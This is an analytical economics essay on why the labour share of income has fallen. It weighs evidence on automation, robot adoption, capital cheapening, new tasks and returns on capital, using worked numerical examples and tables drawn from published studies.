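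| σ | Source of the value | Capital share | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | Gechert and colleagues | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| 0.6 | Middle of Oberfield and Raval's range | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| 0.973 | Glover and Short | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| 1.25 | Karabarbounis and Neiman | 37.6% | 62.4% |

The labour share falls from its starting point of 65 per cent only in the last row. Since most of the evidence favours a σ below one, cheaper capital is a poor explanation of the decline and probably raised the labour share.

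The estimates don't refute the automation account, because they measure how firms respond to prices, not how many more tasks machines can now do.

But if σ is low, it takes more automation to explain a given fall in the labour share. Suppose the labour share in the example falls from 65 to 60 per cent while capital becomes 25 per cent cheaper. In the simplest task model, where λ equals σ, the share of tasks done by machines must have risen by about 6 per cent if σ is 1.25 and by 28 per cent if σ is 0.6. With σ at 0.6, cheaper capital would by itself have raised the labour share, so automation has to offset that rise as well.

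## How much of the fall has been traced to automation

Researchers can't use estimates of σ to measure how many tasks machines have taken over, so they check whether the labour share fell more in firms, regions or industries that automated more. The evidence is strongest for individual firms and weakest for whole economies, where automation can also change the general level of wages.

### Firms that buy robots

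Most of this research is about industrial robots, because customs records and surveys identify the firms that buy them, and because robots do jobs, such as welding, that people used to do. Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, linked Danish records of robot imports to data on firms and their workers. Humlum compared each firm that bought robots with a firm in the same industry that had similar sales and spent a similar share of its wage bill on production workers. After buying robots, firms produced 20 per cent more and their wage bill rose by 8 per cent, so the wage bill fell by 10 per cent relative to output. Spending on production workers fell by 20 per cent, while firms hired more technicians and engineers.

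Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015, of which 598 bought robots. For Spain, Restrepo reports the results of Koch and colleagues (2021). The table compares robot buyers with other firms in each country, with the Danish employment figure also from Restrepo's review:

| | Output, sales or value added | Employment | Labour share |
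| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | +20% | +10% | −10% |
| France | +20% | +11% | −4.3 points (about 10%) |
| Spain | +25% | +10% | −6.5 points |

The French fall is smaller, at 2.7 points, if large employers count for more.

Firms that expect to grow may be more likely to buy robots, in which case the robots didn't cause all of their growth. Grossman and Oberfield describe a study by Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2020), which also found that French robot importers expanded. But when the study compared firms by how many of their tasks robots could do, it found that robots reduced employment and hardly raised sales. Expected growth is a less likely explanation for the fall in the labour share, because a firm that grows without changing its methods also needs more workers. It could still explain some of the fall, since sales can grow faster than pay for a while when demand is strong.

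Some studies of investment find no fall in the labour share. Restrepo lists three, in which firms invested more because of tax breaks in the United States (Curtis and colleagues, 2021), subsidies in Finland (Hirvonen and colleagues, 2022) or more productive foreign suppliers of automation equipment in France (Aghion and colleagues, 2023). Restrepo argues that these firms bought more of the machines they already used, or machines for new products, so workers didn't lose tasks. That fits the Finnish programme, which led firms to buy machinery for new products, but it is less convincing for the French study, where the equipment was meant for automation. The argument would also be circular if researchers called an investment automation only when the labour share fell. But in China, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found a fall of 2 to 3.5 points for a 10 per cent subsidy aimed at robots and computer-controlled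 machine tools.

Koch and Manuylov (2022), in *Measuring the Technological Bias of Robot Adoption*, studied Spanish data from 1990 to 2014. Over that period, the share of firms with robots rose from 17 to 35 per cent, while labour's share of variable costs (wages plus materials) fell from 23 to 14 per cent. They estimated how productive each firm's workers were and found that robots raised this productivity. A 10 per cent rise in workers' productivity lowered the labour share by about 0.3 points, and robots had no further effect on the share once they controlled for productivity.

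This result is consistent with robots causing the fall, since the rise in productivity is itself an effect of the robots. Koch and Manuylov's production function also has fixed weights, like Del Río and Rebelo's, so when σ is below one, a task taken over by a machine can appear as a gain in workers' productivity. Distinguishing the two matters for the whole economy, where higher wages can eventually cancel the effect of more productive workers but not the effect of automation.

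### Why the typical plant's labour share rose

According to Grossman and Oberfield, Kehrig and Vincent (2021) followed US manufacturing plants from 1967 to 2012. Manufacturing's labour share fell over this period, but the median plant's rose. If machines were replacing workers everywhere, the median plant's share should have fallen too.

Kehrig and Vincent traced all of the decline in the labour share to plants whose labour share fell as they grew. Business also moved to plants with below-average labour shares, but this alone can't explain the decline. Ten hypothetical plants of equal size, each with a labour share of 60 per cent, illustrate their finding. In nine of them the share rises to 63 per cent. The tenth automates, its share falls to 33 per cent, and it grows from 10 to 40 per cent of the industry's value added. The average plant's labour share is still 60 per cent and the median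 has risen to 63, but the industry's share has dropped to 51 per cent.

Automation would produce this pattern if only large firms find it worthwhile. Restrepo cites a model by Hubmer and Restrepo (2021) in which automating each task has a fixed cost. The model reproduces both the rise in the labour share at the typical firm and the fall in the aggregate. In Martinez's model, where firms have different machines, the labour share also falls when the most automated firms automate further. Some direct evidence comes from American plants. Grossman and Oberfield report that Dinlersoz and Wolf (2018) used a 1991 survey to identify plants with automated production. Those that had recently invested most in automation had the largest falls in their labour share over the next five to ten years.

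The French data link the pattern more closely to robots. The labour share in French manufacturing fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, although the average firm's share rose by 2.37 points. As in the United States, the decline came from a change in the relationship between firms' size and their labour share. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about 80 per cent of this change to firms that bought robots. These firms were already large, and they grew further while their labour share fell relative to other firms'. Before buying robots, they had about the same labour share as other firms, so the decline wasn't just a shift of business to firms whose labour share was already low.

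A rough calculation suggests something similar. Robot buyers employed about 20 per cent of French manufacturing workers, so if robots lowered these firms' labour share by 2.7 points, the labour share of manufacturing as a whole would fall by about half a point, or more than half of the actual fall. This assumes that robots didn't change the labour share of other firms. Acemoglu and colleagues found no such change, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of more than a point in either direction.

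Demand may also explain part of the American pattern. A plant whose product becomes popular can raise its price and sell more without paying its workers more, so its labour share falls as it grows. Kehrig and Vincent found that prices differ between plants with high and low labour shares, which suggests that technology isn't the only cause.

### Regions with more robots

Firms that buy robots take some customers from their competitors. In France, when competitors accounting for 10 per cent of a firm's market adopted robots, the firm's employment fell by about 2.5 per cent. Robot buyers hired more people, but after combining their gains with their rivals' losses, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the average amount of adoption in their data reduced an industry's employment by 3.2 per cent.

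Comparing regions captures some of these side effects, since workers and rival firms are often in the same area. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe. The European figures help separate advances in robotics from local conditions in America. According to Restrepo, one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.8 per cent and the fraction of people in work by 0.4 percentage points, relative to less exposed zones.

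Acemoglu and Restrepo's well-known study of commuting zones doesn't measure the effect of robots on the labour share, because no labour share data exist for those areas. The lower wages and employment they found don't imply a lower labour share, since local output could have fallen as well. The study does support the idea that robots differ from other capital. When Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the analysis for all capital, and for computers and other information technology, they found the opposite pattern for wages and employment.

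According to Grossman and Oberfield, Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that the labour share fell in German regions with more exposure to robots, relative to other regions. Each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but service firms hired enough people to leave total employment unchanged.

### Industries and whole countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in US industries, going from no robots to ten per thousand workers, the level in metalworking, lowered the labour share by 5 points. At that rate, the whole economy would need more than 20 robots per thousand workers, more than twice the level in metalworking, to account for the eleven-point fall in the US labour share since 2000, so robots alone can't be the main explanation.

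Later work therefore includes other machines. *Tasks at work*, a handbook chapter by Acemoglu and colleagues, measures automation using data on robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, such as self-checkouts and computer-controlled machine tools. Together, these three measures account for half of the variation across US industries in how much the labour share changed from 1987 to 2016. They fit car manufacturing well, where robots were widely used and the labour share fell a lot, but fit poorly in parts of the transport sector, where the labour share also fell a lot with little measured automation.

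Restrepo describes this result as explaining half of the decline, but that is a stronger claim than explaining half of the differences between industries. If the labour share had fallen by another five points in every industry for some unrelated reason, automation would still account for half of those differences but for a smaller part of the decline. The figure also misses automation that affects every industry equally. If every industry had adopted the same payroll software to the same extent, the software would explain none of the differences, however many clerks it replaced.

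The handbook chapter then treats the part of each industry's decline in labour share that these measures predict as the amount of work lost to automation. On this basis, US workers lost 19 per cent of their tasks between 1980 and 2016 and gained 22 per cent from new ones. These figures aren't separate evidence that automation lowered the labour share, because Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the losses from changes in the labour share.

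Acemoglu and colleagues divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country. Groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks to automation had about 12 per cent lower wage growth. In the full model, automation accounts for 55 per cent of the differences in wage growth between groups.

But the same model leaves about 82 per cent of the shifts in demand between these groups unexplained. Automation explains only 14.5 per cent, and new tasks another 2.1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues call this gap the "missing technology puzzle". Far more Americans have degrees than in 1980, which should have lowered graduates' relative wages. Those wages rose instead, so demand for graduates must have grown by much more than the change in wages suggests.

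The 82 per cent refers to demand for some workers relative to others, not to the fall in the labour share. But if the missing technology is automation that the measures don't capture, automation may have lowered the labour share by more than they imply. If the technology instead made graduates more productive, it may have had little effect on the labour share.

The best-known estimate for whole countries comes from Autor and Salomons (2018). They studied 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007 and measured total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital can't account for. If productivity in an industry grew across many rich countries at once, they took this as a sign of automation. Grossman and Oberfield give the estimated effects on the labour share:

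| Effect | Change in the labour share |
| --- | --- |
| In the industry where productivity grew | −5.2% |
| In its suppliers and customers | −2.6% |
| Through changes in final demand | −0.7% |
| Through shifts between industries | −1.7% |

Together these effects lowered the labour share by about 10 per cent, or seven percentage points from a starting level of 67 per cent. Autor and Salomons acknowledge that their measure includes productivity growth unrelated to automation. A better fertiliser, for example, raises TFP in farming without automating any of the farmer's tasks.

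### What comparisons between industries leave out

Estimates like these can imply a larger fall in the labour share than the one that occurred. Restrepo reports that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023) classified patents by whether the invention replaces workers in some task. When automation's share of an industry's patents rose by one percentage point, the industry's labour share fell by 1.3 points. In most countries, automation's share of patents rose by about 10 points between 1980 and 2015. Together, these figures imply a fall of about 13 points in the labour share, well over twice the global decline that Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated.

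The main reason not to do this multiplication is that comparing industries removes any change in wages that is common to all of them. Take two industries of equal size, each with a labour share of 65 per cent and a σ of 0.65. Workers become 15 per cent more productive in industry A and 5 per cent more productive in industry B. Firms can get capital at a constant rental rate, so the average wage rises by about 10 per cent:

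| | Industry A | Industry B | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour share at the old wage | 63.8% | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| Labour share at the new wage | 64.6% | 65.4% | 65.0% |

At either wage, the labour share is 0.8 points lower in industry A, where productivity grew by 10 points more. This comparison correctly measures the difference between the industries, but the overall share hasn't changed because the rise in wages has offset the average effect. A researcher who inferred from the comparison that technology had lowered the overall share by 0.8 points would therefore be wrong.

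Grossman and Oberfield apply this argument to Autor and Salomons' study. If technology only makes workers more productive, a one per cent improvement lowers an industry's costs by θ per cent, where θ is the labour share, so its TFP rises by θ per cent. At given wages, labour income changes by σ − 1 per cent relative to capital income. A regression on TFP growth should therefore produce a coefficient of:

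(σ − 1) / θ = (0.65 − 1) / 0.65 ≈ −0.54

Autor and Salomons report a coefficient of −0.579. Grossman and Oberfield conclude that this result is consistent with almost all productivity growth having come from workers becoming more productive. Such growth does not affect the aggregate labour share in the long run, so the seven-point estimate could be entirely an artefact of the method.

The match may be less close than it looks, because Grossman and Oberfield's formula gives the change in labour income relative to capital income. The labour share changes by only 1 − θ times as much, so the predicted coefficient is about −0.19. If Autor and Salomons' coefficient refers to the labour share, as Grossman and Oberfield describe it, more productive workers would account for about a third of that coefficient. The general objection still holds, because a regression on TFP mixes automation with technologies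 that have no lasting effect on the labour share.

The objection is weaker for studies that measure robots or other specific machines. When machines take over tasks, higher wages can offset only part of the fall in the labour share, and the wage gains from automation seem to have been small. In the handbook chapter's model, automation raised average US wages by 4.4 per cent between 1980 and 2016. With a σ of 0.6 and a constant rental rate, this would raise the labour share by about 0.4 points. In Humlum's model of the whole Danish economy, robots raised average real wages by 0.8 per cent, which would have an even smaller effect on the labour share.

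These wage estimates come from models and are only as reliable as the models' assumptions. The same is true of Eden and Gaggl's estimate that information and communications technology explains about half of the US decline. They chose their model's parameters to match US data, so their estimate allows for changes in wages, unlike a comparison between industries. But it depends on how easily computers can replace workers in the model. It also combines the effects of cheaper computers with those of tasks moving from workers to machines.

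The evidence that automation lowers the labour share in the firms and industries that adopt it is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much of the national decline it explains. Estimates that it explains around half of the decline in the United States could be right, but none is based on a direct measurement of the aggregate effect.

### AI and the record low of 2026

There is little evidence on whether artificial intelligence contributed to the record low in the US labour share in the second quarter of 2026. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the low largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of older kinds of automation, capital spending, and firms cutting costs and hiring less after the pandemic.

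This is one economist's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the timing of the decline, most of which came before firms could buy chatbots or coding assistants. High inflation, which Roytburg links to oil, also helped push the share down in that quarter.

Daco thinks AI's main effect so far has been to concentrate gains in a few large firms. Those firms may earn higher profits, which could lower the labour share even if AI hasn't taken over many tasks. Daco also thinks the labour share could fall below 50 per cent if the gains stay this concentrated.

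AI investment is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Roytburg reports that US net imports of large computers, including AI servers, reached an annual rate of 450 billion dollars in 2026, up from about 50 billion a year through 2023. An imported server adds to investment and to imports by the same amount, so buying it leaves GDP unchanged. It can lower the labour share only later, when it earns income for its owner or does work that people used to do.

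## Why the labour share was stable during earlier automation

Firms were automating long before the labour share fell. British manufacturers mechanised spinning and weaving during the Industrial Revolution, and American farmers adopted horse-drawn reapers in the nineteenth century and tractors in the twentieth. Investment goods were also getting cheaper before 1980. Yet the US labour share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent for half a century after the Second World War. Explaining the recent fall therefore requires identifying what changed.

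Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that continuous automation on its own would have steadily reduced the labour share. The share was only roughly stable, however. According to *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2021), Charpe, Bridji and McAdam (2020) found long cycles in the labour shares of the United States, Britain and France since the late 1800s. These cycles differ from the steady decline that two centuries of unopposed automation would have caused.

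### New tasks for workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the labour share stayed stable because new tasks returned work to labour. Nineteenth-century technology took work from artisans and farmhands, but it also created jobs for machinists, engineers, clerks and managers.

Suppose production takes 100 equally important tasks, of which machines do 40, and the task elasticity λ is one. The labour share is then 60 per cent. If firms automate five more tasks, it falls to 55 per cent. If five new tasks for workers then replace five that machines did, the labour share returns to 60 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. The labour share stays constant if new tasks appear as fast as firms automate old ones.

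To measure the two effects, they start with the change in each US industry's labour share and subtract the part that changes in wages, rental rates and worker productivity would have caused if σ were 0.8. They treat the remainder as a change in the mix of tasks, counting it as displacement if it is negative over a five-year window and as reinstatement if it is positive.

Between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year, and reinstatement raised it by about as much. After 1987, displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, and reinstatement weakened. Growth in total pay per head of population slowed from 2.44 to 1.33 per cent a year, partly because productivity grew more slowly.

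This accounting infers new tasks from changes in the labour share instead of counting them. If an industry's labour share rises because its markup falls, the method records new tasks. It also records random fluctuations as displacement and reinstatement. Suppose two industries of equal size neither automate nor gain new tasks, but the labour share randomly rises by one per cent in one and falls by one per cent in the other. The method records displacement of 0.5 per cent and reinstatement of 0.5 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo use five-year windows to reduce this problem. Both effects are larger with yearly data. They take this as a sign that the longer windows hide some automation and some new tasks, but noise would have the same result. The finding that the two effects balanced before 1987 therefore largely restates the fact that the labour share was stable.

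They check the remainder against other data. Between 1987 and 2017, it rose more in industries whose occupations had many new job titles in the 1991 edition of a US government dictionary of occupations. It fell more in industries that adopted robots, and robot adoption accounts for 17 per cent of the differences between industries. Neither Chinese imports nor offshoring predicted it. These checks make the interpretation more credible for recent decades, but they provide little evidence about 1947 to 1987, when new tasks are supposed to have kept the labour share stable.

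Nineteenth-century figures cover only agriculture and industry. Labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870, while its share in industry rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890. Production also moved into industry, where the labour share was higher. This looks like automation on farms and new tasks in factories. But Acemoglu and Restrepo had no data on wages and capital costs by sector, so they assumed that σ was one, which rules out any effect of those costs on the labour share.

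### Machines that improve at every task

Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022) argue in *Understanding Growth Through Automation* that the earlier kind of automation may not have lowered the labour share. In their model, each unit of output requires a fixed list of tasks, so λ is zero. Workers take the same time on any task, but machines need more capital for complex ones. Firms automate up to the task where a machine costs as much as a worker.

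When machines get better at every task, firms automate more tasks but spend less on those already automated. A fall in the price of all capital has the same two opposing effects. Drozd and colleagues find that only one technology keeps the labour and capital shares constant while automation continues at a steady rate. In that technology, the capital a task needs and the number of tasks at each level of complexity both follow power laws in complexity. For a capital share of one third, the capital needed rises with the cube of complexity, and the number of tasks above any level of complexity halves when that level doubles.

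Suppose machines become eight times as productive at every task. Firms then automate tasks up to twice the old level of complexity, which halves the work left for people. The table compares this with an equal improvement at only the newly automated tasks, while wages and the rental rate stay the same:

| | Labour cost | Capital cost, old automated tasks | Capital cost, new automated tasks | Labour share |
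| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 66.7 | 33.3 | – | 67% |
| Better at all tasks | 33.3 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 67% |
| Better only at newly automated tasks | 33.3 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 42% |

This technology adds up to a Cobb–Douglas production function for the whole economy, so σ is one even though λ is zero. All the substitution comes from firms moving tasks to machines when wages rise.

The explanation's main weakness is that it requires σ to be one, but most estimates are lower. If those estimates are right, machines that improved equally at every task would have raised the labour share, so something else must have offset the increase.

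Drozd and colleagues sketch how the power law could arise if new goods appear at random and bring new tasks, and if machines start out bad at each task and improve at a constant rate. So this explanation, too, may require new tasks to keep appearing.

They attribute the change to information technology. Adding a chip and software to a machine has a fixed cost but can greatly simplify the hardware, which is most useful for complex machines. Progress then favours the tasks that people still do, as in the last row of the table. The idea is plausible, but their evidence for it is anecdotal.

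### Richer consumers

Consumers may also have offset the effect of cheaper machines. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. If households shift their spending in this way as they get richer, economic growth raises the labour share.

In Hubmer's model, two forces roughly cancelled until about 1980. Cheaper equipment lowered the labour share within each sector, while growth shifted spending towards services, where the labour share is higher. After 1980 or so, faster progress in equipment began to dominate. Suppose the labour share is 80 per cent in services and 40 per cent in manufacturing, and consumers spend half their income on each, so the overall share is 60 per cent. If cheaper equipment lowers the labour share by two points in both sectors, and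 growth raises the share of income spent on services to 55 per cent, the overall share stays at 60 per cent. If equipment gets cheaper faster and lowers the labour share by six points in both sectors, with the same shift in spending, the overall share falls to 56 per cent.

This account requires capital and labour to be gross substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above one, but most estimates are lower. If the elasticity is below one, cheaper equipment and richer consumers both raise the labour share, and the model can't explain why the share was stable or why it later fell. Hubmer also has to assume that a household that gets richer will spend like households that are already rich.

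Acemoglu and Restrepo's accounting also raises doubts, because shifts between industries had little effect on the demand for labour. But they divided the economy into only about 60 industries, so they would miss a shift within an industry, such as from self-service restaurants to restaurants with waiters.

*Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (2019) also bases its explanation on consumer demand. In its model, people buy more sophisticated goods as they get richer, and automating the production of those goods requires higher-quality capital. This capital stays scarce, so labour keeps a substantial share of income.

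### Slower growth and education

Grossman, Helpman and colleagues explain both the stability and the fall of the labour share with a σ below one. They assume that machines complement skills, so that more education makes firms want more capital relative to labour. When capital gets cheaper, its share of income falls, but education becomes more valuable, so people stay in school longer, which raises the capital share again.

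If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.5 and the capital share is 35 per cent, a 2 per cent fall in the rental rate of capital lowers the capital share by 0.35 percentage points. The capital share stays constant if additional schooling raises it by the same amount. Grossman and colleagues specify a production function for which the two effects cancel exactly in the long run. The model also implies that Karabarbounis and Neiman's σ of 1.25 is too high, because they did not control for education.

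Slower productivity growth disturbs this balance. Suppose growth falls by one percentage point, which lowers wage growth by about one point and the interest rate by two. Future pay is then worth more relative to pay today, so people get more education at any given level of technology. Firms want more capital to go with these skills, and the labour share falls.

*The productivity slowdown and the declining labor share* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2017) calculated that a one-percentage-point slowdown in income growth could explain between half and all of the decline in the US labour share. The 2021 version says only that such a slowdown raises the capital share by several percentage points. Charpe and colleagues found long cycles in which the labour share tended to be higher when income grew faster, which supports the theory.

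But the slowdown may have been smaller than one percentage point. Growth in output per worker fell from about 2 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987 to 1.5 per cent between 1987 and 2017, by Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures. If the effect is proportional to the slowdown, the 2017 estimate would explain between a quarter and a half of the decline in the labour share. The theory also compares long-run growth paths, and the education of the workforce changes slowly, so it doesn't readily explain a sharp fall soon after 2000. The size of the effect depends on how strongly capital complements skills across the economy, which Grossman and colleagues say still needs to be estimated.

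### If automation continues without new tasks

Even without new tasks, the task-price effect can support the labour share for a time if λ is below one, because spending moves to the tasks that people still do. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described in 1967 how services become expensive when productivity grows faster elsewhere.

But the effect has to get stronger and stronger to offset continuing automation. In the simplest task model with a λ of 0.5, the labour share stays at 60 per cent only if machines become cheaper as follows:

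| Tasks done by machines | Cost of a worker relative to a machine |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 1 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 80% | 36 |
| 90% | 182 |
| 99% | 22,000 |

If machines were 22,000 times cheaper than people at most tasks, firms would probably find ways to use them for the rest. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) explain this with a model in which performing a task, even by hand, generates data that make machines better at it. The productivity of machines at a task is proportional to the amount of data raised to a power η between zero and one. With an η of 0.2, doubling the data makes machines 15 per cent more productive.

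If λ is below one, the economy needs some of every task, so data accumulate on all of them. This limits how many times better machines can get at the average automated task than at the most recently automated one, where a machine costs the same as a worker. Machines therefore can't become thousands of times cheaper than workers while workers keep their tasks. The Baumol effect is then too weak to offset automation, and the capital share tends to one. In Farboodi and colleagues' simulations, it reaches one.

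If λ is between 1 and 1/η, the capital share also tends to one, but with no Baumol effect to overcome, because machines take over more tasks and buyers spend more on automated tasks as they get cheaper. When η is 0.2, this range runs from 1 to 5. At higher values of λ, firms may concentrate capital on the tasks machines do best and leave some tasks to workers permanently. In that case, the capital share still tends to one because spending moves to the automated tasks, but wages grow without limit, whereas at lower values of λ they eventually level off.

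If the capital stock is fixed, the economy approaches full automation slowly. With an η of 0.2, the fraction of tasks done by people halves each time the elapsed time increases sixteenfold. If people still did 10 per cent of tasks after 20 years, they would do about 5 per cent after 320 years. But if savers can add to the capital stock, a version of the model with identical tasks reaches full automation, and infinite output, in finite time.

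The result depends heavily on the assumption that data can make machines better at every task without limit. If λ is below one and machines could never do certain tasks, the capital share would tend to zero instead, because spending would move to those tasks as everything else got cheaper. Farboodi and colleagues base their assumption on the finding that AI models' errors fall steadily with more training data. They assume that productivity rises as errors fall, which they acknowledge is a substantial step. They also assume that data never become obsolete and that all firms share them for free.

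The set of tasks is also fixed. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that people would at first have an advantage at new tasks, because no data on them exist yet. But by doing these tasks, workers would generate the data that let machines take over. If data on similar older tasks are useful enough, machines may not need to wait for workers to generate new data. New tasks would then maintain the labour share only if they appeared faster than machines learned to do them.

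## What the account predicts for the return on capital

Automation, cheaper capital and capital accumulation can each raise capital's share of income, though the last two do so only if σ is above one. The three have different effects on what owners earn per dollar of capital, so data on returns can help tell them apart.

### Predictions for each cause

Rearranging the definition of the capital share gives:

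capital ÷ output = capital share ÷ R

When capital is measured in dollars, the rental rate R is a percentage of the capital's value. With a return of 5 per cent, depreciation of 10 per cent and stable prices, R is 15 per cent. If the capital share is 35 per cent and there is no pure profit, capital is worth 2.33 years of output. If the capital share then rises by a tenth, to 38.5 per cent, and R stays the same, the capital–output ratio must also rise by a tenth.

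If people simply save more, firms will use the extra capital only if it gets cheaper to rent. As long as machines keep doing the same tasks, the capital share is proportional to R^(1−σ). With a σ of 1.25, a rise of a tenth therefore requires:

R after ÷ R before = 1.1^(1/(1−σ)) = 1.1^(−4) ≈ 0.683

So R falls by about 32 per cent, to 10.2 per cent, and the capital–output ratio rises by about 61 per cent. Depreciation is still 10 per cent, so the return on capital drops from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The predicted changes are smaller if σ is higher. If σ is 2, the return falls only to 3.6 per cent and the ratio rises by 21 per cent.

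Cheaper investment goods also lower the rental rate of a machine. But if savers supply any amount of capital at a return of 5 per cent, the return eventually goes back to 5 per cent. The return is higher in the meantime, because a new machine costs less but at first earns as much as an old one. With σ at 1.25, the price of machines has to fall by 32 per cent to raise the capital share by a tenth. Firms then use 61 per cent more machines per unit of output, but the value of capital relative to output rises by only 10 per cent because each machine is cheaper.

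Automation raises the return while capital is scarce. In the earlier example with a λ of 0.5 and machines half as expensive as workers, giving machines a tenth more tasks raises the rental rate by 26 per cent if the capital stock is fixed, and the return rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. The higher return attracts investment, which eventually brings it back to 5 per cent.

The table compares the long-run results:

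| Cause of the higher capital share | Return on capital | Value of capital ÷ output | Quantity of capital ÷ output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulation, σ = 1.25 | 0.2% | +61% | +61% |
| Cheaper investment goods, σ = 1.25 | 5% | +10% | +61% |
| Automation, any σ | 5% | +10% | +10% |

A high, stable return is therefore evidence against the accumulation account but not against the automation account. A return that kept rising for decades would be harder to explain by automation, unless something stopped investors from adding capital.

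### What happened to returns

Returns on government debt are a poor guide to the return on capital, as Gomme, Ravikumar and Rupert (2015) conclude in *Secular Stagnation and Returns on Capital*. Farhi and Gourio (2018), in *Accounting for Macro-Finance Trends*, compare averages over two periods, using Gomme and colleagues' method for the first two rows:

| | 1984–2000 | 2001–2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
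| Return on all capital, before tax | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Return on business capital, before tax | 8.6% | 10.5% |
| Operating surplus ÷ capital, nonfinancial corporations | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Real interest rate, one-year government debt | 2.8% | −0.3% |
| Real interest rate, ten-year government debt | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Investment as a share of GDP | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Capital ÷ output | 2.13 | 2.28 |

Whether the return on capital rose depends on the measure. It rose by 1.9 percentage points for business capital, but the increase for nonfinancial corporations is smaller than its standard error. Farhi and Gourio describe returns as stable or slightly rising, and they warn against relying much on significance tests when the series are this short. No measure shows a fall, while safe interest rates dropped by about three percentage points.

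More recent figures suggest that returns have stayed high. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Returns for Domestic Nonfinancial Business* (2026) gives official rates through 2024, and the Bureau (2026) describes corporate returns that year as steady. Michael Feroli also finds that returns have been high since the pandemic. But safe rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, so the gap between returns and safe rates may have narrowed since Farhi and Gourio's data end.

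These numbers are strong evidence against the idea that accumulation lowered the labour share. Between the two periods, the share of corporate income that didn't go to labour rose from 29.9 to 34.0 per cent, an increase of 14 per cent. With a σ of 1.25, accumulation could have caused this increase only if R had fallen by 40 per cent and the capital–output ratio had risen by 90 per cent. The ratio actually rose by 7 per cent.

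Automation does better, predicting a 14 per cent rise in the capital–output ratio at a constant R, about twice the actual rise. The rest of the increase in capital's income came from a rise in the return before depreciation, from 14.0 to 14.9 per cent. The higher return could mean that the capital stock was still catching up with automation. In that case firms should have been investing heavily, whereas investment fell slightly as a share of GDP. Slower growth explains some of this weakness, because an economy that grows more slowly needs less investment to keep its capital–output ratio steady.

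The fall in safe rates is a bigger problem. Liu and Tai (2016), in *Slow Credit Recovery and Excess Returns on Capital*, explain that in standard theory the return on capital should follow the safe rate. When bonds pay less, firms can borrow more cheaply and invest until the return on capital falls too. If R had fallen by the same three points, from 14 to about 11 per cent, a capital share of 34 per cent would require a capital–output ratio of about 3.1, but the actual ratio was 2.28. So either the cost of using capital fell by much less than the safe rate, or some of that 34 per cent wasn't a payment for capital.

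Liu and Tai suggest that firms couldn't borrow enough. In the 27 quarters after the third quarter of 2009, private credit grew by about 18 per cent, compared with more than 55 per cent in the 24 quarters after the 2002 recovery began. When credit is tight, only the most profitable projects go ahead, which raises the average return, and weak demand for funds lowers the safe rate. This may explain the years after the financial crisis, but it can't explain the whole gap between the two. Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas (2017) point out in *Rents, Technical Change, and Risk Premia* that safe rates had been falling since the early 1980s while the return on capital stayed roughly constant.

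*There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (Jacobo, 2023) treats profitability as a general weakness of technology-based explanations. In its task model of the postwar US economy, automation helps explain the labour share and the capital–output ratio, but most of the movement in profitability comes from elsewhere.

### Barkai's case that capital's share fell

Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, argues that much of the income economists attribute to capital is pure profit. To separate the two, Barkai estimates what firms would pay to rent each type of capital they use. In one of the paper's examples, an office costs 5 per cent of its value per year to use, while a laptop costs 41 per cent because it wears out quickly.

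For the whole US nonfinancial corporate sector, Barkai starts with the cost of funds, a weighted average of what lenders and shareholders require. Allowing for depreciation, price changes and taxes then gives R per dollar of capital, which Barkai calls the required rate of return. Fitted trends give these values:

| | 1984 | 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of funds | 11.3% | 6.3% |
| R per dollar of capital | 18.9% | 13.3% |
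| Capital share | 32% | 25% |
| Pure profit share | −5.6% | 7.9% |

The labour share fell by 11 per cent over the same period and the capital share by 22 per cent. Firms had 49 cents of capital costs for each dollar of labour costs in 1984, and 42 cents by 2014. The profit share rose by 13.5 percentage points, which was worth about 14,600 dollars per employee in 2014.

Barkai concludes that firms did not replace labour with capital on a scale that could explain the falling labour share, since the share of income spent on capital fell even faster than the share spent on labour. This is strong evidence against theories in which cheaper capital lowers the labour share, because in those theories firms respond to a lower R by spending a larger share of their income on capital. It is weaker evidence against automation, because if σ is below one, a large fall in R can reduce capital's share even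 as machines take over more tasks.

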